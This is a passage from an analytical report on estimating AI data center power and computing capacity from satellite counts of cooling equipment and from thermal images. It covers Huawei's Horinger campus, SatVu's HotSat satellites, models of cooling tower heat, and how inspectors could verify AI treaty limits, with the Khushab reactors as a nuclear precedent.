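| Rack occupancy of 60% or 100% | 64,000–107,000 |
| Building 5 idle, or Building 2 already running | 41,000–104,000 |
| Building 5 filled with newer Ascend 950 chips | 64,000 |
| Same IT power per 910C as at the VNET site | 90,000 |

The result depends most on the cooling estimate and on which buildings are running. A company announcement or a thermal image could show which buildings are running, but the cooling estimate would still be uncertain.

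The published interval is roughly a factor of two either way. For the cooling model, Epoch AI expects 80% of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to about 1.54 for a 90% interval if the errors follow a log-normal distribution. When independent errors multiply, the squares of their logarithms add. If the study used this figure, the cooling model accounts for

(ln 1.54)² ÷ (ln 1.98)² = 40%

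of the squared spread. A perfect measurement of cooling capacity would then narrow the range only from a factor of 2.0 to about 1.7. More than half of the uncertainty lies in the steps between the cooling equipment and the chips' performance.

The local cooling design could also change the estimate. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a design common in the region, in which liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop and there is no central chiller plant. Towers at such a site don't have to reject compressor heat, which accounted for a factor of about 1.16 at Omaha, so the same towers could support up to 16% more IT power. Horinger's roofs have air-cooled chillers as well as towers, so the full correction probably doesn't apply there.

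Cottier and Bye checked their result against the supply of chips. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and the Horinger estimate implies that the site had used about 11% of them by August. This is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites, but the check is loose because even the top of the estimate's interval would need only about a fifth of the chips sold.

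### Cooling density as a sign of AI use

Sparse cooling is good evidence that a building does not hold a large AI cluster, because the chips' heat has to be removed. If each of the three towers on the North building were as large as one of Omaha's two-fan towers, they could reject about 45 MW of heat, enough for about 34 MW of IT power. Those 34 MW are about 60% of the capacity of the least powerful AI building at Horinger and would support about 17,000 H100-equivalents if every server used 910C chips. The towers are probably smaller than Omaha's, since the South buildings have many more of them, plus chillers, for 60–110 MW per building. Excluding the zone may still leave out some AI computing.

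The inference would fail if the North buildings blew outside air through their halls, as Amazon's data centers do. Inner Mongolia's climate would make that practical for much of the year. The North buildings closely resemble the heavily cooled ones, which makes this less likely, but an analyst would want to rule out large air openings in the walls before assuming that all the cooling equipment is on the roof.

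Dense cooling is weaker evidence that a building does contain AI chips. Cottier and Bye write that modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. The contrast is smaller for Huawei's hardware. A CloudMatrix system fills 16 racks, so at 1.5 kW per chip each rack averages about 36 kW, compared with 120 kW for a GB200 rack. Uptime Institute puts the vast majority of racks well below 10 kW and notes that companies' smaller AI clusters can have much less dense racks than the largest clusters. A building with moderate cooling could therefore house a modest AI cluster among ordinary servers.

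Ordinary servers could also need dense cooling if there were enough of them. At 10 kW per rack, Building 5's 110 MW would supply 11,000 racks. If each rack and its share of the aisles took up three square meters, the racks would need 11,000 square meters on each of the three floors. If the building is much smaller than that, ordinary racks are an unlikely explanation.

Huawei's documentation describes servers at Horinger designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the campus specializes in AI. Together with the dense cooling, this makes AI use likely in all four buildings, though Cottier and Bye acknowledge that the campus probably serves a variety of customers. If a quarter of the operating power went to non-AI work, the estimate would fall to about 61,000 H100-equivalents.

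Separating AI buildings from ordinary ones is especially important in China, where total data center capacity is a poor guide to AI capacity. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of the total differ by a factor of up to 15. Their own figure is over 24 GW, which excludes about 20 GW of scheduled projects and another 30 GW of announced ones. Including those projects would triple the total, though none of them has working servers yet. At 1.5 kW each, all the 910C chips sold by March 2026 would need about 1.4 GW, or 6% of the 24 GW. Assuming that most of the country's data center power goes to AI would overestimate its AI computing capacity many times over.

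The density of rooftop equipment may become less useful if Huawei changes its buildings. The company's stacked design puts the cooling layer at the bottom, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei Debuts World's First 3D Data Center Architecture* (2026). An empty roof would not be a reason to exclude such a building.

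## A Texas bitcoin mine seen in infrared: measuring heat instead of counting machines

In December 2025, the British company SatVu published a thermal satellite image of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can help an analyst tell whether a cooling unit is running. According to SatVu (2025), the image has a resolution of 3.5 meters and shows which of the site's rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active.

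The site is a bitcoin mine, where computers do the repetitive calculations that secure the currency and turn electricity into heat just as AI servers do. But Texas miners often shut their machines off for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so an idle cooling unit may belong to a hall full of computers that will be running again within hours.

The image was about two years old when SatVu described the activity in it as near-real-time. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* reports that the satellite worked from June to December 2023.

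SatVu published the image without naming the mine or giving temperatures, megawatts, or operating records to confirm which units were running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points to a Rockdale mine owned by Riot Platforms and says it uses 700 MW, but that figure doesn't come from the image. The image shows that a satellite can distinguish warmer from cooler equipment at a computing site. SatVu's interpretation of the cooler units as dormant is reasonable, but the company sells such images.

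The thermal image's 3.5-meter pixels are too coarse for counting cooling units. A tower fan at Google Omaha would cover about two pixels and a 30-square-meter chiller about two and a half, so neighboring units would blur together. An analyst would have to count the units in an ordinary image and overlay the thermal image.

### Images from HotSat-2

SatVu's replacement satellite, HotSat-2, reached orbit on March 30, 2026 (SatVu, 2026). Its first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), showed refineries in Cuba and India and a gas liquefaction plant in Australia. HotSat-2 imaged the Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. SatVu also wrote that the Australian plant was running at 50% of capacity, but didn't explain how it got that number.

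HotSat-2 had begun commercial service by June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). In August, SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) compared the satellite's observations of Golden Pass, a gas export terminal in Texas, on two dates. HotSat-2 recorded no discernible heat from the terminal's first production line on May 3, but on July 9 it recorded heat at the turbine exhausts and along entire rows of air coolers. The firm AllSource Analysis matched the warm spots to the known equipment layout and concluded that the line was operating.

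The coolers at Golden Pass blow outdoor air across tubes of hot fluid, as a data center's dry coolers do, so HotSat-2 could probably detect a row of dry coolers starting up. The terminal was an easier case, though, because its turbine exhausts, which helped confirm the conclusion, are much hotter than anything in a data center's cooling system.

UP42's *SatVu*, a listing in an online catalog of satellite images, includes a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene, Texas, possibly the Stargate site. The British remote-sensing trade body BARSC cautions that whether commercial thermal imaging performs as claimed will depend on sustained delivery and customers' own checks.

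### Why a surface temperature is not a heat flow

HotSat-2 customers receive a map of *brightness temperature*, the temperature at which a perfectly black surface would give off the radiation the camera recorded. A real surface gives off only a fraction of what a black surface at the same temperature would, and that fraction is its *emissivity*. Bare galvanized metal might have an emissivity of 0.3. On a clear night, such metal at 40 °C would read about 15 °C in HotSat-2's band, because it emits little and reflects the cold sky. Painted, plastic and wooden surfaces cause much smaller errors. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, report emissivities of 0.98 and 0.95 for the decks of two cooling towers at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility in South Carolina.

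Moisture in the atmosphere also absorbs some of the radiation before it reaches the satellite. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that sensors built to measure sea temperature correct for this by comparing two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers. HotSat-2 works at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, so it cannot make that comparison, and the sensors that can make it have much coarser pixels. Comparing similar units within one image is therefore more reliable than using the temperature of any one unit, because the atmosphere affects the whole campus about equally.

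Sunlight is a larger problem. Full sun delivers roughly 1 kW per square meter. That comes to about 111 MW across the roofs at Microsoft Fairwater, where the first building has an estimated 369 MW of IT power. A dark roof absorbs most of the sunlight and can become hotter than the cooling equipment. Some sunlight also reflects into the camera at HotSat-2's wavelengths. Images taken late at night avoid most of these effects.

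Wind cools a warm surface even when the load stays the same. If 200 W per square meter leaked through a machine's casing, the casing would settle about 18 °C above the air temperature in still air, but only about 8 °C above it in a breeze of 5 meters per second.

The greatest difficulty is that nearly all the heat leaves in moving air, which the camera hardly sees. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene has an estimated capacity of 1.74 MW. If its top covers 30 square meters and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, the extra radiation comes to

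30 m² × 6.1 W per m² per °C × 10 °C = 1.8 kW,

or 0.1% of the heat the chiller can reject. To get from this trace to the total, an analyst needs a model of how the machine's surface temperature depends on its load, its fan speed and the weather.

Cooling towers are harder still, because they shed most of their heat as water vapor. In the earlier example of a tower at full load, the air left at 32 °C, exactly the temperature at which it had entered. Aleman and Garrett report measurements from one cell of a real tower, in the H-Area of the Savannah River Site:

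| H-Area tower cell | Average cooling of the water | Exhaust air compared with intake air |
|---|---|---|
| Fan on | 3.55 °C | 1.2 °C cooler |
| Fan off | 1.31 °C | 7.3 °C warmer |

With the fan on, the cell cooled the water nearly three times as much as with it off, yet its exhaust was cooler than the outdoor air. If the water flow was similar in both cases, an analyst who assumed that warmer exhaust meant more heat removed would have been wrong. The weather explains part of the contrast, since the fan-off measurements came only from autumn and early winter, while the others began in July.

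### Working back from a tower's temperature to its heat

The Savannah River National Laboratory built a model to solve this problem for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government. The agency wanted to estimate activity at sites suspected of making weapons of mass destruction. Cooling towers there often ran with their fans off and seemed to release little heat compared with their design capacity. There were few measurements of towers operating that way.

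The laboratory therefore collected its own data. *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)* describes the first campaign, at a six-cell tower in the F-Area. The researchers recorded air and water temperatures, humidity, wind and the speed of the exhaust air, and photographed the tower with thermal cameras from helicopters. They studied two more towers in 2005.

Aleman and Garrett's model starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower. It uses that temperature, the weather, and the flow rates of air and water to calculate how much the water cools and how warm the exhaust air should be. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the one in the image. The water flow and the temperature drop then give the heat, as in the conversion for Google Omaha.

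The table gives results for the two towers where the researchers compared long series of water temperatures with the model. The last column is the average error of a single reading divided by the average measured drop.

| Tower cell | Measured drop | Model's average | Average error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area, fan on | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C | 19% |
| H-Area, fan on | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C | 22% |
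| F-Area, fan off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C | 65% |
| H-Area, fan off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C | 53% |

Averaging many readings removed almost all the error at the F-Area tower when the fan was on. At the H-Area tower, the model's estimates were still 16% too low on average, so more readings would not have helped.

The relative error could be smaller at a heavily loaded data center, where the water cools more. At the flow permitted for Google Omaha's first two buildings, each degree Celsius of cooling corresponds to about 38 MW. Errors of 0.60–0.77 °C would come to 23–29 MW, or 11–14% of the 212 MW that the towers reject under standard conditions. An estimate with that error would be useful because neither the fan count nor the permit shows the actual load.

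However, these errors describe only the tower model. The researchers gave it measured water temperatures, whereas an analyst would have to infer the water temperature from an image. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) explains that this is difficult because the radiation depends on the tower's materials and internal shape, and then passes through the vapor plume. To correct for this, the laboratory's software uses a formula fitted to 32,400 simulated cases. With the sample values in Aleman and Garrett's manual, including a fan-blade emissivity of 0.90, the camera reads 1.8 °C too low. Lowering that emissivity to 0.5 would increase the error to 6.1 °C.

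For the tower whose saturated exhaust leaves at 32 °C, reading the exhaust 1.8 °C too low would lower the heat estimate by about a quarter, and an error of 6.1 °C would lower it by about three quarters.

The camera also needs a clear view into the opening around the fan. Aleman and Garrett note that satellites usually can't resolve the opening, so the software combines its temperature with those of the rim and the surrounding deck. At more than about 45° from vertical, the rim typically hides the opening completely, and an estimate from the deck and rim alone is much less certain. Some towers have open basins of hot water on top, which make the estimate easier.

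Other studies used the vapor plume. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* found that the plume's highest infrared temperature changed clearly as a reactor at the Georgia nuclear plant shut down. Estimates of the plume's volume from ordinary video were less accurate, typically 20–30% above the simulated volume and in one case double it. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images* (Sobecki, 2023) later combined visible plumes with weather data and got within 6–12% of the observed output on average. A good weather model can therefore give a better estimate of load than plume size alone, but the method works only when a plume is visible.

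In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues measured a lake's heat loss from the variation in temperature across its surface. In the laboratory, this variation increased linearly with the heat leaving the water, between 400 and 1,800 W per square meter. The method is attractive because an error that shifts every pixel equally doesn't affect the variation. However, a lake also releases heat from the sun, which an analyst would have to subtract to find the heat from the servers.

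### Which units run, and when a site starts up

The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than operation, because little changes at a finished data center apart from the cars outside. Thermal images could show more about operation. At Abilene in late March 2026, four buildings had their chillers, but only two of the buildings were in use. A thermal image showing cold chillers at the other two would have suggested this before Oracle's report did. Warm chillers there would have been weaker evidence that the servers were running, since installers could have been testing the chillers.

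Counting only the warm units can lower the maximum power estimated for a building. If 40 of the 78 chillers at one Abilene building were warm on a hot night, they could reject at most 40 × 1.74 = 70 MW of heat, which would allow for 63 MW of IT power after the usual 10% for electrical losses. But if the operator spreads the same load across all 78, every chiller will be warm, and the maximum will be no lower than the one from counting all the chillers.

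The best time to look depends on the equipment. Dry coolers are easiest to judge because the liquid inside them has to be hotter than the air to release heat. A working cooling tower may match the air temperature on a summer night, so an analyst could mistake it for an idle one. In winter, a tower that blows out air at 20 °C into air at −5 °C should be obvious.

Transformers provide a second check because they warm up as more current flows through them. At buildings without separate cooling units, such as Amazon's, they may be the clearest sign of load in a thermal image. A connected transformer stays slightly warm even when the servers it feeds are idle, so an analyst should compare it with others on the same site instead of treating any warmth as proof that servers are running.

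SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers investors a way to tell when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before the company announces it. The precision depends on how often the satellite gets a clear view. The two published images of Golden Pass show only that visible activity began sometime within a 67-day period. SatVu says its monitoring works in any weather, but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared.

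An earlier US government satellite with 20-meter thermal pixels observed the cooling systems of five nuclear power plants for about two years. Garrett, in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, reports that this yielded 10 to 33 good clear-sky images, or one every three to ten weeks, and used simulations to fill the gaps. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to offer 20 passes a day, according to Payload. Even then, a week of unbroken cloud could leave the start date uncertain by a week.

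## A treaty limit on power: what a cooling count could prove to an inspector

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may do without supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance. An inspector could use a cooling count to look for an undeclared site, to check the power of a declared one, or to notice that a site has grown.

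### Limits in computing and in megawatts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

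Two other 2025 proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limit a site's computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would each require a license for sites above one speed and ban sites above a higher speed.

None of these limits is in megawatts, so the table converts them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. The table uses that rate and the H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit formats. If a treaty counted 16-bit operations, the power figures in the last four rows would double.

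| Limit | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, largest unmonitored cluster | 16 | 0.02 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, license: 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 51 | 0.07 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, license: 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 510 | 0.7 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban: 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 5,100 | 6.6 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban: 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 51,000 | 66 MW |

These conversions go out of date quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a computing speed that takes 66 MW of H100s would take about 10 MW of chips four years newer. If a treaty set a fixed power limit instead, the computing capacity it allowed a site would grow by the same factor each year.

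A power limit also loosely controls the size of a training run. A site with 100 MW of H100s has about 77,000 of them. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about 190 days. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, any AI site large enough to recognize by its cooling would need monitoring, so a more precise power estimate would make no difference.

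### Finding an undeclared site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. Their evidence is a software classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

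Cooling equipment helps explain the cutoff. A 10 MW AI site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to have cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

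Unusual buildings still produce many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If software scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as there are real sites. Bitcoin mines would add more. The United States has at least 137, which total 10,275 MW and average 75 MW each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

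The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic and considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations aren't already known. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, though it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in satellite images while looking for one of Meta's. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (90% interval 30% to 79%). That figure is weak evidence about what inspectors would miss, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and doesn't try to be complete.

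A government that wanted to hide a site could copy the design of Amazon's halls or cool with sea water, either of which would leave few or no cooling units to count. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site, even one of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Records of chip sales give a rough upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. At 1.3 kW each, a million chips would need 1,300 MW, enough for 130 sites of 10 MW each.

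Such a government might also generate its own electricity to stay out of grid records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as possible because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But the power plant would add heat. A reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 260 MW of waste heat while supplying 130 MW to the servers, so the site would have to remove 390 MW of heat in all.

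If the agreement also tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

### Checking a site declared at 100 MW

Suppose that a treaty limits each site to 100 MW of IT power, a country declares a site at exactly that level, and an analyst's cooling count gives 140 MW. As described for Google Omaha, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Assume that the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value follows a bell curve centered on zero. Then 10% of estimates are too high by more than a factor of 1.4, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

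ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.263.

An estimate of 200 MW for a 100 MW site would be

ln 2 ÷ 0.263 = 2.64 standard deviations too high,

which happens about 0.4% of the time. If the inspector had no reason beforehand to expect one power level more than another, these would also be the chances that the site complies: about 10% after an estimate of 140 MW and 0.4% after one of 200 MW.

Inspectors would usually have such a reason, because most declarations may be honest. Suppose that of 100 sites declared at 100 MW, 95 have 100 MW and five secretly have 200 MW. Both kinds of site are about equally likely to produce an estimate of 140 MW, because 140 is 1.4 times 100 and 200 is about 1.4 times 140. That estimate therefore leaves the chance that the site complies at about 95%. An estimate of 200 MW lowers the chance to 37%, which is still far above the 0.4% from the simpler calculation.

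The next table shows what would happen if inspectors visited every site whose estimate exceeded a chosen level.

| Estimate that triggers a visit | Honest sites visited, out of 95 | Violators visited, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 MW | 9.5 | 4.6 |
| 170 MW | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 200 MW | 0.4 | 2.5 |

If an estimate above 140 MW triggered an inspection, about 14 visits would find nearly all the violators, so the cooling count would be a good way to choose where to send inspectors. It would be poor proof of a violation, since two of every three sites inspected would be within the limit. It would also miss most small violations, since the estimate for a 120 MW site would exceed the trigger only 28% of the time.

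The treaty would need to specify whether it limits IT power or total facility power, and whether it limits capacity or power in use. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power has a total facility power of 140 MW, so confusing the two could make a compliant site look like a violator. A cooling count gives a ceiling on a site's power, as in the dispute over Colossus 2, so extra chillers would violate a limit on capacity but wouldn't prove that the site had exceeded a limit on power in use.

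### Errors that a larger count repeats

Counting more machines of the same type does little to narrow the estimate. Suppose the 100 MW site has 66 chillers of 2 MW each, and the analyst mistakes them for a 2.8 MW model. The estimate is 140 MW, and a second analyst who counts the same 66 chillers in a sharper image will also get 140 MW.

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one machine to the next. If the capacity estimate has a shared error and each machine also has an independent one, then

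total error² = shared error² + independent error² ÷ number of machines.

With a shared error of 25% and an independent error of 20%, the total error is 32% for one machine, 25.1% for 66 and 25.0% for 660.

Whether errors are independent or shared matters most when a country has many similar sites. Suppose that ten sites with the same chillers each declare 100 MW and each get an estimate of at least 140 MW. An honest site has a 10% chance of getting an estimate that high. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening at all ten honest sites is one in ten billion. If the sites share a single error, the chance is still 10%. An inspector who treated the ten estimates as separate evidence could be almost certain of a violation and accuse an honest country.

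A different kind of evidence, such as a substation's size, helps more. If it gives an independent estimate that is also accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, the geometric mean of the two estimates is accurate to within a factor of about 1.27 equally often. When that mean is 140 MW, the 10% in the simpler calculation falls to 3.5%.

Misreading the type of cooling invalidates the calculation. At Microsoft Fairwater, this mistake made the estimate at least three times too high. Under the log-normal curve, an error that large has a probability of about one in 70,000, yet Epoch AI made one while building a database of only dozens of sites. If analysts misread the type at 2% of sites in a way that at least doubles the estimate, a site honestly declared at 100 MW has about a 2.4% chance of being estimated at 200 MW or more, six times the earlier 0.4%. The opposite mistake, taking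 cooling towers for dry coolers, could hide a violation by making the estimate several times too low.

### Noticing growth

The shared error largely cancels when an inspector compares a site with its own past. If 66 chillers supported 100 MW, then 99 of the same model can support about 150 MW. The inspector doesn't need to know each chiller's capacity to make this comparison, but still has to find out whether the new chillers are spares.

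Overhead images are also useful for checking a construction schedule. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. A press release of April 21, 2025 described the steel structures as complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been still not quite complete in August. By then, Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

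A count can settle a legal question without being converted to megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but that an aerial photograph showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12. A treaty could likewise have each country declare the number of cooling units at a site, since an inspector can count them far more accurately than anyone can estimate their capacity.

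Inspectors would need frequent images, since a site growing as fast as Colossus 2 did in early 2026 could add 100 MW in 22 days. They would also miss growth in computing capacity that needs no extra cooling, such as when a company replaces old chips with more efficient ones.

### The doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they considered it hard to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from such images.

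The Federation of American Scientists agrees that a satellite can't see chips, but says images can still verify construction independently of the company and support broad estimates of capacity. It recommends them as one layer of verification among several. It draws a parallel with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own team of satellite image analysts for checking nuclear sites.

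The reply is partly convincing on power. Epoch AI launched its database about a year after Heim and Pilz wrote, and an estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. But that estimate is of capacity, and their doubt about consumption still holds for ordinary images.

Their doubt about chips is harder to answer. Epoch AI's own figures range from about 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the Ascend 950DT chips it expects at Huawei's Horinger site to about 1,400 for the newest building at Google Omaha. That fivefold difference is much larger than the usual error in the power estimate. If a treaty limits computing capacity, an inspector would learn more by reading the label on one rack to identify its chips than by measuring every fan more precisely.

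### The cooling towers at Khushab

Nuclear analysts faced a similar problem at Khushab, in Pakistan, where heavy-water reactors make plutonium for weapons. How much plutonium a reactor can make depends on its thermal power, the rate at which it produces heat. The Khushab reactors shed that heat through cooling towers with fans. In 2006, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated from satellite images that the second reactor, then under construction, could exceed 1,000 MW of thermal power, but the US government's estimate was far lower.

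Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used the horizontal area of the cooling towers to set an upper bound on the power of the Khushab reactors in Pakistan, and got 40–90 MW for each of the three completed reactors. Patton concluded that the method can work for other small reactors with such towers. *Pakistan begins operating third Khushab plutonium production reactor* (2014), from IPFM, an international panel of experts on nuclear materials, gives 40–50 MW.

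Patton's range is 60 MW give or take a factor of 1.5, similar to Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. If a reactor's true power is 45 MW, the middle of Patton's range is a third too high, which is unsurprising for an upper bound. Pakistan hasn't published the true figure, so the error is unknown. Still, the power estimated from the towers was less than a tenth of the 2006 estimate.

Analysts also used the towers to tell when a reactor was running. In *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers*, Brannan (2010) noticed what looked like steam blurring some of the fan blades in an image from December 31, 2009, and took it as a sign that the second reactor had at least begun initial operation. As with the plumes at Horinger, the steam didn't show how much power the reactor was producing, which strongly affects how much plutonium it makes. IPFM calculates that a reactor of 40–50 MW would make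 about 5.7–7.1 kg a year at 50% of capacity and 9–11.5 kg at 80%. If the power could be as high as Patton's 90 MW, the yearly output could range from 5.7 kg to about 20 kg, enough for one to five warheads at IPFM's 4–5 kg each.

In Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015), the analyst Mansoor Ahmed dismisses the idea that more cooling towers mean the later reactors are more powerful, calling it speculation. The extra towers could be spares, as could extra chillers at a data center.

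Khushab is an encouraging precedent for estimating heat, but a less useful one for estimating computing. Reactors of the same type produce roughly the same amount of plutonium per megawatt of heat, while computing per megawatt can differ fivefold between AI chips.

### What a declaration could add

An inspector has to guess several things that the site's operator already knows. The operator could easily declare them without revealing which chips are inside or what they are used for.

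The most useful fact is the model of each cooling unit, with the air and water temperatures for which the manufacturer rates it. This would identify the type of cooling and let an inspector use the actual machine's capacity instead of a typical one. An inspector could compare the declared model's fans and dimensions with an overhead image, but a country might name a model of the same size with less capacity, so an inspector should also read the nameplates during a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adapting an IAEA practice called design information verification to check that data centers have no hidden rooms, and inspectors could read the nameplates at the same time.

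For dry coolers, the declaration should also include the temperature of the liquid that enters them. In the earlier example, the same 66 units could support four times as much IT power when that liquid was 15 °C hotter. The operator could raise the temperature after an inspection, so a sensor that keeps a record would be better than a single reading.

Knowing the number of spare units would make the cooling overhead less uncertain. If the declared models and temperatures gave the capacity to within 10%, and the declared spares gave the overhead to within 5%, the combined estimate would be within about 11%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that both figures are 80% ranges. An estimate of 140 MW for a site declared at 100 MW would then be very hard to explain by chance.

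But spare machines can also run. A site with 100 MW of IT power produces about 110 MW of heat, including electrical losses, and needs 55 chillers of 2 MW. If it has 66, the operator can truthfully declare 11 spares. With all of them running, the site could support

66 × 2 MW ÷ 1.1 = 120 MW of IT power,

so the treaty would have to state whether the limit applies to the site with or without its spares.
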